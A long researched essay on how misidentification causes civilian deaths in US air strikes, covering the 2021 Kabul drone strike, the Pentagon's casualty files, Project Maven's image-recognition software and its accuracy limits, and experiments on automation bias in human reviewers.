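On 26 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an attack at the airport killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans. Three days later, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in a Kabul courtyard and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The misreading that led to the strike began with a building.

General Kenneth McKenzie described the day stop by stop at a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, his staff received more than 60 reports of imminent attacks, and a white Corolla came up repeatedly. They also believed ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of ISIS, was using a particular compound to plan attacks, and they had as many as six drones watching it. At 8:52 a.m., a white Corolla arrived there.

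Two men got out, took a bag from a third and drove away. The drones followed the car to an office, where three men later unloaded bags and jugs. At about the same time, an intelligence report suggested that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies in Kabul. In the afternoon, men at the office loaded the car with items that analysts took for explosives. The driver dropped off his passengers and, at 4:51, backed into a courtyard about three kilometres from the airport. A man walked up to the car, the analysts took him for an accomplice, and the missile struck at 4:53.

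The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, a US aid group, and the office belonged to the group. New York Times reporters reconstructed his movements from the group's security camera footage, as they explained in *How the NYT's Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War*, an article from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). He had collected a laptop for his boss, and the supposed bomb parts were canisters of water for his family.

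Carrying bags and jugs to a car would hardly have looked suspicious if the car had not first stopped at the watched compound. When McKenzie admitted the mistake on 17 September, he still said the compound was definitely associated with ISIS-K. He first said that rockets were launched at the airport from the compound the day after the strike, then later in the briefing said they came from near it. The Times reporters concluded that the alleged safe house was a family home. Outsiders can't fully settle the disagreement because the US intelligence is classified, but rockets fired from near a house are weak evidence about the people living in it.

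McKenzie said the strike was not rushed, because the cell had followed the car for eight hours, but he also said there had been no time to develop a pattern of life. Both statements can be true, because following one car for a day does not show what is normal at the places where it stops. Ahmadi's colleagues told the Times reporters that he regularly filled his canisters at the office, so watching the office for a few more days might have shown that this was routine.

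The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, interviewed 29 people, 22 of them directly involved. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), he found no violation of law and blamed execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias. Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new information as support for existing beliefs. Unlike automation bias, it can occur without a machine suggesting the answer. Stars and Stripes (2021) reported that Said linked the bias to stress after the airport attack and wanted a cross-check in which somebody asks what else the images might show.

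He also found that video of the courtyard showed a child two minutes before the launch, though the strike cell had reported only two adult men. McKenzie had described the footage more mildly, as briefly showing a few partly hidden figures. Truthout, citing the Times, reported that a CIA drone had also filmed children moments before the missile hit.

The same belief seems to have affected what officials said afterwards. The Times sued to obtain Central Command's inquiry and received 66 partly redacted pages, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report on failed Afghanistan drone* (2023). Fox News' *Afghan family continue to mourn lives lost in botched US drone strike* quotes the Times' finding that analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes, and within three hours had assessed that at least three children were dead. Three days after the strike,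 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff still called it "righteous". In December 2021 the Pentagon announced that it would not discipline anyone.

Said warned against generalising from what he called a "very unique" strike, carried out quickly and under great threat. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* disputes this, arguing that his own account raises questions about the methods behind the whole drone programme.

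### The Pentagon's civilian casualty files

The Times investigation offers some evidence on that dispute. Starting in March 2017, Khan requested the military's internal reviews of claims that its strikes had killed civilians in Iraq and Syria, and the newspaper sued to obtain them. It received 1,311 of at least 2,866 reviews. They covered September 2014 to January 2018 and totaled more than 5,400 pages. The military had previously published fewer than 20. Reviewers had judged 216 of the 1,311 claims credible, meaning the strike had more likely than not harmed civilians.

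Khan and her colleagues searched the files for recurring failures, which military officials admitted they had not done. They also visited the sites of 60 credible cases and about three dozen that the military had rejected or not yet assessed. In 35 credible cases they found the exact point of impact and spoke to survivors and witnesses. Khan compared satellite images from before and after each strike. She told GIJN that she avoided giving witnesses details from the files, in case they simply confirmed them.

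According to Reason's *Will America's Military Reckon with the Reckless Murders Perpetuated by Its Drone*, the Pentagon's records attribute only 4 percent of cases to misidentified targets. At the sites the Times visited, misidentification accounted for nearly a third of civilian deaths. The percentages are not directly comparable, because one counts incidents and the other counts deaths. The Times sites were also not a random sample, and one very deadly strike can greatly change a share of deaths. In July 2016, for example, US special operations forces bombed what they thought were three ISIS staging areas near the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar. They reported killing 85 fighters, but had hit houses where families were sheltering and killed more than 120 villagers.

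The military's reviews probably also missed misidentifications. Reviewers interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. The command that had approved a strike often reviewed it too, frequently using the same video that had misled it. Some reviewers dropped a claim of about 30 deaths in the Mosul neighbourhood of Siha without checking any video, because they could not find the neighbourhood, although Google Maps lists it as "Sihah".

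Neither percentage matches the Joint Chiefs' 2015 statement that most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets. Khan found that in more than half of the credible cases, one or two civilians had entered the target area after the crew fired. The Joint Chiefs may have been thinking of earlier wars. Misidentified targets seem to cause a minority of incidents but a much larger share of deaths, which makes sense because a crew that mistakes a crowded house for an enemy position aims at the people inside.

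### Why hours of video can mislead

Khan found that in some cases crews had only seconds of footage before a strike, hardly enough to tell whether civilians were present. Analysts who don't know local habits can also miss civilians in longer footage. Analysts reported no civilian presence where families were sleeping through the day during Ramadan or staying indoors to avoid the summer heat. Drone cameras cannot see through roofs, trees or the tarpaulins that shade market stalls, so video of an empty street is weak evidence that the houses beside it are empty.

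A military spokesman, Captain Bill Urban, replied that targeting staff who face credible threats often do not have "the luxury of time". Lack of time explains some dynamic strikes, especially those in support of troops under fire. But Khan also found that strikes planned well in advance, when analysts had time to ask how people in the area lived, frequently killed civilians.

Staff also misread what the cameras did show. In Ramadi in November 2015, observers saw a man dragging an "unknown heavy object" into a building they took for an ISIS position. The object was a child, who died in the strike. Elsewhere, staff mistook men on motorcycles for an attack formation, and rescuers running towards a bombed building for fighters. One file described people opening gates as an ISIS tactic.

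Watching for longer does not reliably correct such readings. In Raqqa in December 2016, coalition forces watched a building for six hours before a strike that killed at least seven civilians. According to Airwars, they had wrongly concluded that the people there were carrying weapons and wearing tactical vests. Once observers believe a building is hostile, anyone who enters can look like another fighter, and extra hours may only make the observers more confident. More video helps most when somebody is also looking for signs that the first judgement was wrong.

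The person approving a strike did not always hear about civilians who were visible in the footage. Khan found cases in which analysts missed them or left them out of their messages. In Mosul in January 2017, a crew attacked a building that controllers had assessed as an ISIS position. Three families were sheltering inside, after ISIS had ordered at least one of them to move there. Someone typed "looks like children as well" only towards the end of the attack.

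Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser, studied civilian deaths for the Joint Chiefs in 2018. He told Khan that better technology had encouraged the military to attack in places it would once have avoided, such as city streets, rather than to lower the risk to civilians. If he is right, better cameras could make the average strike more accurate without reducing the total number of deaths. Khan also reported that almost all of one researcher's findings had been cut from the study's final version.

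### The 2022 action plan

In January 2022, a few weeks after the Times published its investigation, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin gave the Pentagon 90 days to draft a plan for reducing civilian harm. The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan followed in August. Its measures against misidentified targets and confirmation bias included red teams, staff who challenge the accepted reading of the evidence. This is close to the cross-check Said had wanted after the Kabul strike.

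The plan also introduced civilian-harm teams, whose staff map civilian surroundings, assess who is present and propose less harmful ways to strike. It called for operational commands to have "civilian environment teams" made up of intelligence analysts, civil engineers and specialists in local populations and infrastructure. A team could warn a commander that families tend to gather in the strongest house on a street, or that a clinic shares a wall with a police post. The plan also set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to advise commands and study past incidents. It called for a common database of civilian-harm reports so that staff could look for patterns across cases, as Khan had done.

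These measures would have helped with some of the earlier failures more than others. In Kabul, a red team might have asked why a bomber would spend the afternoon driving colleagues home. In Mosul, specialists might have warned that displaced families had probably moved into nearby houses, but only if they had done so before the snipers opened fire. The Kunduz crew mainly needed the no-strike list on board and a rule to check any new coordinates against it. Red teams and civilian-harm teams also need enough staff to keep up with the strikes, and the Pentagon later cut many of those posts.

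## 2017–2026: what software can tell about a building from above

The analysts who followed the white Corolla through Kabul in 2021 had no software to interpret the video. The Pentagon had been developing such software since 2017 under the name Project Maven. A member of the Maven team later claimed that the ten Afghans would have lived if resistance at Google, an early contractor, had not delayed the work. Kraus (2026) quotes him in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

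The claim is plausible for the last two minutes before the launch, when software might have detected someone in the courtyard whom the strike cell had not reported. It is much less plausible for that morning, when analysts mistook an aid group's office for a stop on a bomber's route, because finding a person in an image is a different task from working out what an office is for.

People often use "identifying targets" to describe three different software tasks. Object detection finds things such as vehicles in an image. Change detection compares images of one place from different dates to find what has changed. Building-use classification infers what a building is used for from images and other data. Only building-use classification addresses whether a building is civilian, and only indirectly. The US military has published less about it than about the other two tasks.

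### Finding an object

A detector works on a single photograph or video frame. Developers train it on thousands of pictures in which people have drawn a box around every object of interest and labeled it with a type from a fixed list. For a new picture, the detector returns boxes, each with a label and a score between 0 and 1. The operator sets a threshold, perhaps 0.5, and the screen shows only boxes that score above it.

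Developers usually report two measures:

precision = correct boxes ÷ all boxes shown

recall = correct boxes ÷ all objects really there

Suppose a frame contains 100 trucks and the program shows 80 boxes, 60 of them on trucks. Its precision is 75 percent and its recall is 60 percent. Lowering the threshold finds more trucks but usually adds false alarms. An "accuracy" percentage may refer to either measure or to something else, so it's hard to interpret without knowing how the testers counted.

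The program can report only the types of object on its list. *xView* (Lam et al., 2018) describes a public training set that the Pentagon's innovation unit and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency released. It contains about a million objects of 60 types, in satellite images with 30-centimetre pixels. The list distinguishes several kinds of truck and ship, but most structures fall under broad labels such as "building", "shed" or "facility". A detector trained on it could find the clinic in the invented army compound and correctly label it a building, but that label would not help the planner decide whether it is civilian.

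Detectors mostly fail on objects that are small, partly hidden or unlike the training pictures. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged. He thought it worked better in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets. Schools and barracks are rarely hidden, so finding the building is easier than checking whether it is civilian.

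### Project Maven's first detectors

Maven began with object detection in drone video. US drones were recording more than staff could watch. In one case that Manson described to the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, five people stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot (Bateman and Manson, 2026, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*). For a first demonstration, a colleague of Marine colonel Drew Cukor paid a startup $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone footage. According to Kraus, the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The deputy defense secretary approved Maven in April 2017, and Cukor ran it until late 2021.

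The team had to have something in use by the end of 2017. That December it installed its software at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia where US special forces were stationed. The operators found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found, with a contractor's help, that it could sometimes pick out people and vehicles. During one raid the software marked someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed.

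The list of object types was a problem here too. Manson told Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) that Microsoft, one of the contractors, decided early on that finer categories were too hard and reduced the list to two, people and vehicles. An object might cover as few as three pixels. Experienced human screeners could tell a weapon on a man's shoulder from a basket of groceries, and the Pentagon had hoped for software that could distinguish men, women and children. A program that only labels someone "person" does not help anyone decide whether that person is a lawful target. Manson stressed that this was an early case and that the algorithms have since improved.

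Even a correct detection can contribute to a wrongful strike. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was on the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an article for Airwars, reports that Maven's software detected a vehicle the human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in an attack. Barakat, a farm worker, later said that he and two friends were driving home from an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

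If Barakat's account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road. Nobody had established who was in it. A detection also draws attention to something observers would otherwise have overlooked, and in a raid there may be very little time between noticing a vehicle and firing at it.

### What the accuracy figures measure

The most quoted accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times's summary, the software identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Bloomberg's comparison was of how well each recognised tanks, and the bad weather was snow.

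In Manson's book, Kraus says the first models' detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time, which suggests a precision below 50 percent. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) relays another passage from the book, in which detection accuracy in new terrain with uncertain conditions was below 30 percent and at times below 10. That passage isn't specifically about Somalia, and low "accuracy" could mean that the software missed objects or that it detected objects that weren't there.

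None of these numbers measures how often software mistakes a school for a barracks. A tank looks much the same whoever is in it, so software that scores 60 percent on tanks could score far higher or far lower on buildings. The comparison with analysts also has limits. The analysts got about one tank in six wrong, and a person checking the software's boxes might do better than either alone, or worse if the boxes influenced their judgement.

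The 2024 accuracy figures are also a poor guide to the software that US forces used in 2026, because retraining can change performance quickly and no newer official figure appears to be public. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's models had not been adapted to tanks or snow, Manson told Carnegie. The US team collected more satellite images and pressed its contractors to retrain the algorithms overnight, partly on images of the long column of Russian armour outside Kyiv. The results improved enough for the Americans to start passing locations to the Ukrainians.

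Retraining worked in Ukraine because anyone familiar with armoured vehicles can look at a tank in the snow and label it. Labelling a building by its use requires information that often isn't in the picture.

### A score of 90 percent and an accuracy of 25

Users may treat the score on a box as the probability that the label is right. That reading holds only if the program is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of its detections with a score of 0.9 are correct. Developers test calibration by grouping detections with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share that was correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

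ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ N) × |accuracy_b − score_b|

Here n_b is the number of detections in group b and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated program has an error of zero.

An experimental US Air Force program did very badly by this standard, although the Air Force reported only rough percentages. Major General Daniel Simpson described the test in 2021, in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Developers first gave the program data from a sensor with an oblique view of a single surface-to-surface missile. They then switched to a sensor with a nearly vertical view of several missiles. The program was right about 25 percent of the time, but its confidence was 90 percent. If every detection had scored 0.9, the calibration error would have been 0.65.

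Simpson was describing a test in which the viewing angle and the number of missiles changed, although Military Times describes the result as performance "in real conditions". He blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software. The test matters for buildings because satellites photograph them from many angles, and a change of angle can hide a gate or expose a wall. A calibration check that used only pictures like those in the training set would not have revealed the problem.

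Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, calls algorithms "brittle" if they fail outside a narrow set of conditions. Developers of driverless cars can partly fix this by collecting more pictures of pedestrians and streetlights. Pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle are much harder to get, so military developers increasingly generate artificial ones. A high score on the screen can also lead people to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias.

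### Finding that a site has changed

Change detection needs two images aligned so that each pixel covers the same patch of ground in both. People mark the changed areas in example pairs to train the program. The program then gives each pixel in a new pair a change score, and the pixels that score above a threshold form a map of changed areas.

Published results look strong. Chen and Shi (2020), in *A Spatial-Temporal Attention-Based Method and a New Dataset for Remote Sensing Image Change Detection*, released 637 pairs of images of Texas taken 5 to 14 years apart, with pixels of 50 centimetres. Leading programs now score about 0.9 on this set by the F1 measure, which combines precision and recall:

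F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The people who labelled the benchmark's images marked only buildings that had appeared or disappeared. If somebody divides a compound with a wall, opens a gate to the street and paints a sports court, the correct label is still "no change". A program can therefore score very well on the benchmark without having learned to detect the alterations that matter when part of a barracks becomes a school.

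Programs trained to report every change between two satellite images produce many false alarms. Shadows move, trees lose their leaves, cars come and go, and tall buildings appear to lean in different directions when the satellite's angle changes. If the two images are misaligned by a couple of pixels, every roof edge can produce a false line. A new wall 30 centimetres thick is about one pixel wide in the sharpest commercial image, so it looks a lot like a false line. An operator who filters out small changes to reduce false alarms may filter out the wall too. The wall's shadow can make it easier to find.

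The choice of image dates matters as much as the quality of the program. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, the wall between the Minab school and the neighbouring naval compound appeared between 2013 and 2016. Comparing images from 2024 and 2026 would not reveal this change, because the wall is in both. Staff would need an image from before the conversion, ideally from when someone last confirmed the database entry. Comparing each new image only with the previous one works if someone reviews every pair and records what they find.

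Even a correct alert does not show what the change means. A new wall might separate a school from a barracks, or one army unit from another. US rules require new vetting when a target's function has visibly changed, so an analyst has to decide whether the wall indicates a change of function.

### Judging what a building is used for

A building-use classifier takes as input a picture of a building and usually some of its surroundings. Developers may add the date, the location, map data or photographs from the street. The classifier gives a score to each category on a list, and the scores normally add up to 1. If the list contains only "school" and "military facility", the classifier can only label a warehouse as one of those two.

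The labels come from sources other than the image, such as government registers or volunteer-edited maps. Any mistakes in those records end up in the training set. If a register still lists a converted barracks as military, the program learns to label similar buildings as military. The test set may contain the same mistake, in which case the wrong answer counts as correct.

The best-known public dataset is *Functional Map of the World* by Christie, Fendley and colleagues (2018). It has more than a million satellite images from over 200 countries and 62 categories of building or land use, including educational institutions, hospitals, places of worship and military facilities. Many sites were photographed on several dates, and each image comes with information such as its location and the angle of the sun. Adding this information improved the results.

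Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021), in *WILDS*, used part of this dataset to test how well a model works when conditions change. They trained a standard model on images taken before 2013. It correctly classified about 60 percent of other images from the same years, but only 53 percent of images from 2016 onwards. For African images from that later period, the figure was 32 percent. Images from Africa made up only about 2 percent of the training set.

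The regional figure is more relevant to targeting than the average. A military planning strikes on an enemy country can rarely send people to check what buildings there are used for, so its reliable labels probably come from elsewhere. A model trained on those labels may have learned to recognize schools by yellow buses and running tracks, which schools in the target country may not have. Larger models, first trained on captioned web pictures, have since raised the African score to just under half, so the gap can shrink without local labels, but it hasn't closed.

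Street photographs help because they show signboards, entrances and people, but they are hard to combine with overhead images since the two views don't line up. In *Model Fusion for Building Type Classification from Aerial and Street View Images*, Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues (2019) got a precision of 68 percent by feeding both into a single network, the common method. They raised this to 76 percent by training separate models on each kind of picture and combining their answers. They used only four categories (commercial, residential, public and industrial), so a school would count as public, and arguably a barracks would too.

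Map data can be more useful than either kind of picture. If a public map names a building as a school, nobody needs to infer its use from the roof. The map may be wrong or out of date, but a conflict between the map and the target record is a good reason to check the building again. Staff can find such conflicts with an ordinary database search.

### Looking for schools with Giga

UNICEF and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), both UN agencies, launched Giga in 2019 to connect every school to the internet. Many governments had no complete list of their schools, so the project also set out to map them. This mapping is the closest civilian equivalent to the search needed to compile a no-strike list, because it looks for ordinary schools in places with poor records.

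In work for UNICEF published in 2021, the mapping company Development Seed trained models on satellite images of known schools and of other places. The models then searched new images for areas likely to contain a school. Human mappers checked the results and confirmed about 18,000 previously unmapped schools in Kenya, Rwanda, Sierra Leone, Ghana and Niger. Even in the country where they did best, the models missed about 20 percent of the schools already on the map.

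The human check was essential because schools are a small minority of buildings. Suppose a province has 100,000 buildings, of which 200 are schools. A program that finds 90 percent of the schools and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other buildings will flag 180 schools and 998 other buildings. Its precision, the share of flagged buildings that are schools, is about 15 percent. If half the buildings in the test set were schools, the same program would have a precision of about 99 percent, so reported precision depends heavily on the share of schools in the test set.

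Giga can tolerate both kinds of error fairly well. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of a mapper's time, and a missed school gets internet later. When staff use similar software to look for protected buildings near a target, a false alarm takes up an analyst's time, but a missed school may get no further check. A command with enough analysts to review them could reasonably accept hundreds of false alarms to find a few more schools.

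A model trained on known schools probably misses some kinds of school more often than others, because it finds buildings that resemble its training examples, such as long classroom blocks around a bare yard. A school in a converted house or barracks has fewer of these features, and it may also be missing from the register that supplied the training labels.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question in ordinary words and answers in words. Its developers train it on huge numbers of pictures paired with text, so it isn't limited to a fixed list of building types. An analyst can ask what a building might be used for, which features support that reading and which don't fit it.

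Tests on satellite images have been discouraging so far. *GEOBench-VLM* (Danish et al., 2025) tested a range of models on more than 10,000 questions about satellite images. The best answered 41.7 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, about twice the rate of random guessing. These questions covered many tasks besides building use, and developers have since released much stronger models, so the figure may badly understate what a 2026 model can do.

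A newer model might still have trouble with this task for reasons unrelated to its general ability. A reply that a building "appears to be a barracks" has no calibrated confidence score unless someone adds and tests one. The model may also base its answer on the wording of the question. An analyst who asks it to describe "this military compound" has already given it the assumption that needs checking.

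Language models could be more useful for reading text than for reading images. A school may have a website, a listing on a map or a page of exam results, and a language model can search for these in the local language. It isn't clear whether US forces use them this way. Manson told Carnegie in March 2026 that the language models used alongside Maven were speeding up decisions rather than finding targets in images.

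### A school in a former barracks

A converted building usually keeps a structure suited to its old use. A two-storey block with a corridor and rows of equal rooms can hold soldiers or pupils, and only the roof is visible from above. The surroundings may be even more misleading. Classifiers often do better when the image includes neighbouring ground, because a runway or a row of storage tanks helps identify the buildings beside it. But next to a working military base, the same context pushes a civilian building's score towards "military".

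The signs of the school are small, recent additions, such as a dividing wall, a separate gate and a painted court. Developers often shrink each picture to a standard size before training, which may erase some of these details. Converted buildings are also rare in training sets, so a model has few examples from which to learn that a painted court should count for more than a parade ground next door.

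A calculation with invented numbers shows how a program can respond sensibly to such evidence and still give the planner the wrong answer. Suppose 5 percent of buildings that stand in recorded military compounds are really schools. The image shows a playground, which is ten times as common at schools as at barracks. Bayes' rule gives

odds of a school = (5 ÷ 95) × 10 ≈ 0.53

which is a probability of about 34 percent. The most likely category is still "barracks", and a screen that displays only the top label will say so. Yet a one-in-three chance that the building is a school is plainly a doubt of the kind that triggers the presumption of civilian status in Article 52(3). For this purpose, the screen should show the second-best answer, and staff should treat even a modest score for a protected use as a reason to check.

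The starting figure of 5 percent also depends on the target database. If software uses the recorded function as an input, an old entry can outweigh what the new image shows. A classifier that ignores the entry would give a more independent check, which the reviewers in Belgrade needed, but it would be less accurate in the many cases where the entry is right. A command could run both versions and have an analyst review the buildings on which they disagree.

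Determining whether a building is a school today still requires evidence of current use, such as drone video, local reports or a recent post on the school's own website, because even improved software can't tell from an image.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Laboratory tests can't show whether Maven's software changed the number of civilians killed. For an article, Shabibi tried to find out from records of US strikes in Somalia, where Maven's models had been trained on thousands of hours of local drone footage. He compared Airwars' records for the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with those for the two years after. The counts below are Airwars' figures as Bot Mutiny reports them, and the last row is calculated from them by division.

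| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19, a difference that a few very deadly strikes could produce.

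The comparison can't isolate Maven's effect because the rules for strikes changed in the same year. In March 2017, the Trump administration reportedly declared parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". Earlier rules had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Oladipo writes in *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (2026) that the 2017 changes lowered the threshold for strikes, let lower-ranking commanders approve them and relaxed the standard of certainty about civilian harm. Each change would probably increase strikes and deaths even without new software. Shabibi also mentions greater use of private contractors.

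It is unclear exactly when the looser rules took effect. Airwars reported that General Thomas Waldhauser, who commanded US forces in Africa, told journalists in April 2017 that he would keep the Obama-era criteria even though he no longer needed White House approval. Strikes did not increase until July, but 33 of the 35 that Airwars had counted under Trump by the time of its report came after that. The increase therefore began about five months before Maven arrived, so Shabibi's "before" period includes both the old pace of strikes and the new one.

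The date Maven arrived also doesn't reliably show when it was used. If the operators at Baledogle disconnected the software at first, some strikes in the "after" period cannot have relied on it. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, and Shabibi himself thinks it is nearly impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

The counts are also disputed. The Intercept (2020) compared Airwars' figures with those of US Africa Command, which had admitted to killing only two civilians in Somalia in more than a decade. Airwars' figures were much higher. But according to an analysis on Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, Airwars attributes some strikes by other forces to the United States. The analysis covered 30 incidents from 2023, 21 of which Airwars itself had marked as contested. If such misattribution affected both of Shabibi's periods equally,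 it would inflate the totals without changing the trend much, but nobody has shown that it did.

Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. His figures support that limited conclusion, but they do not show that the software made things worse, since Maven could have prevented some mistakes while the looser rules caused more. Palantir, whose Maven Smart System later displayed Maven's detections, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. Testing that claim would require the Pentagon to disclose which strikes used Maven's detections and what reviewers did with them.

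## 2004–2026: experiments on people checking machines in a hurry

US policy requires people to exercise judgement over the use of force, so a person normally reviews what targeting software produces. How much the review protects civilians depends on how often the reviewer notices when the software, or the record it relies on, is wrong. Researchers have measured this with students, cadets and members of the public, mostly in tasks such as telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft. None of the main experiments asked anyone to tell a school from a barracks, and only one set out to isolate the effect of time pressure.

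Reviewers with automation bias trust the machine too much. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which reviewers reject the machine's output despite having evidence that it is more reliable than the alternative.

Trusting a machine too much and trusting it too little have both led to deaths. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to faults in the system's automated tracking and identification, and partly to an organisational habit of relying on its automatic settings. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the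 plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, acted on their own mistaken judgement.

### Planning strikes against the clock

Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot, applied the idea of automation bias to urgent military decisions in a 2004 paper. She argued that once people accept a computer's solution as correct, they tend to disregard contradictory information or stop looking for it, and that time pressure can make this worse. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (2006), she also warned that decision aids raise problems of accountability, which designers should consider when they lay out the screen. A case study of Airbus and Boeing in CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* concludes that cockpit interfaces contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots.

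Cummings later helped test time pressure directly. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had 16 people, mostly MIT students, assign Tomahawk cruise missiles to planned missions. Participants could match missiles to missions by hand or ask the computer for a plan. The computer's plan always met the fixed requirements, such as the right warhead and navigation equipment, but usually wasn't the best one available.

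In the calmer version, participants had five minutes to plan. The hurried version began the same way, but after three and a half minutes new orders reversed the missions' priorities, and participants had 90 seconds to plan again. The odds of asking the computer for help were twice as high in the hurried version (95 percent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Scores did not change significantly, either because the pressure was mild or because the computer's help made up for it. Participants in the hurried version also had to plan twice, which could have led to more requests for help even without a tight deadline.

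Several participants said afterwards that they should have used the computer once the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Others had refused to use it because they didn't know the algorithm and had heard that its plans were imperfect. The participant with the best score in the hurried version accepted the computer's plan and then changed the assignment of one pair of missiles.

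A military would probably want its reviewers to behave like that participant. But in that task, the computer's plan was never seriously wrong and all the relevant facts were on the screen. An analyst checking whether a barracks has become a school may have to look for facts that aren't on the screen.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn ran a much larger test, with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They had five practice rounds without a time limit, then ten real rounds with a limit of either ten or seven seconds.

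In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly chose whether the advice was right. Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of these rounds. Some of the changes corrected a mistake, so this figure is not an error rate.

When the advice came from an AI, participants' chance of changing their answer depended on how much they knew about the technology. Horowitz and Kahn estimated it at 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, rising to a peak of 25 percent for people in between and falling to 16 percent for those with the most. They compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The differences are only a few percentage points, so they are a weak basis for choosing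 who should review targets.

Participants were about 3.4 percentage points more likely to change their answers in the harder rounds. These rounds had both a shorter time limit and pictures that hid more of the aircraft, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from haste.

It is also hard to know how much of the switching was bias, because many participants were bad at the task, and someone who is close to guessing has good reason to take advice. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5. Those who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers on an AI's advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for those who had got every round right.

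In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted clear mistakes only in the easier rounds, where a careful participant could confirm the right answer from the picture.

The cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9 percent of the rounds with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0 percent. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the rates estimated with a statistical model were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians. The rates must have been higher among people who started with the right answer, since people who were already wrong could not switch from right to wrong.

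The cadets had also got 77 percent of their practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians, and knew more about AI. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for both differences. Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the gap but acknowledge they can't prove it. The civilians had taken the test three years earlier, and fewer than half of the invited cadets completed it.

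The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to how well tested their adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", but in 4.6 percent when testing was still under way. The civilians made almost no distinction. This suggests that a command could help trained reviewers by telling them how often its software is right about a particular type of site, if somebody has measured it.

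Both experiments differ from target review in ways that may make people look more independent than they would be at work. Participants answered before seeing any advice, whereas a target reviewer usually starts with a file that already lists the site as a barracks. The experiments also tested only errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and not errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system gave no warning. An old database entry is likely to cause an error of omission, because nothing on the screen prompts anyone to ask whether the site has changed.

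The time limits don't closely match wartime practice either. Some reports described reviews lasting seconds in Gaza, though Kahn and colleagues consider those reports probably wrong. US Central Command reportedly used Maven in 2026 to bring decisions to senior commanders in minutes. Someone with ten minutes could look for evidence that nobody could find in ten seconds, but neither experiment measured how much the extra time would help.

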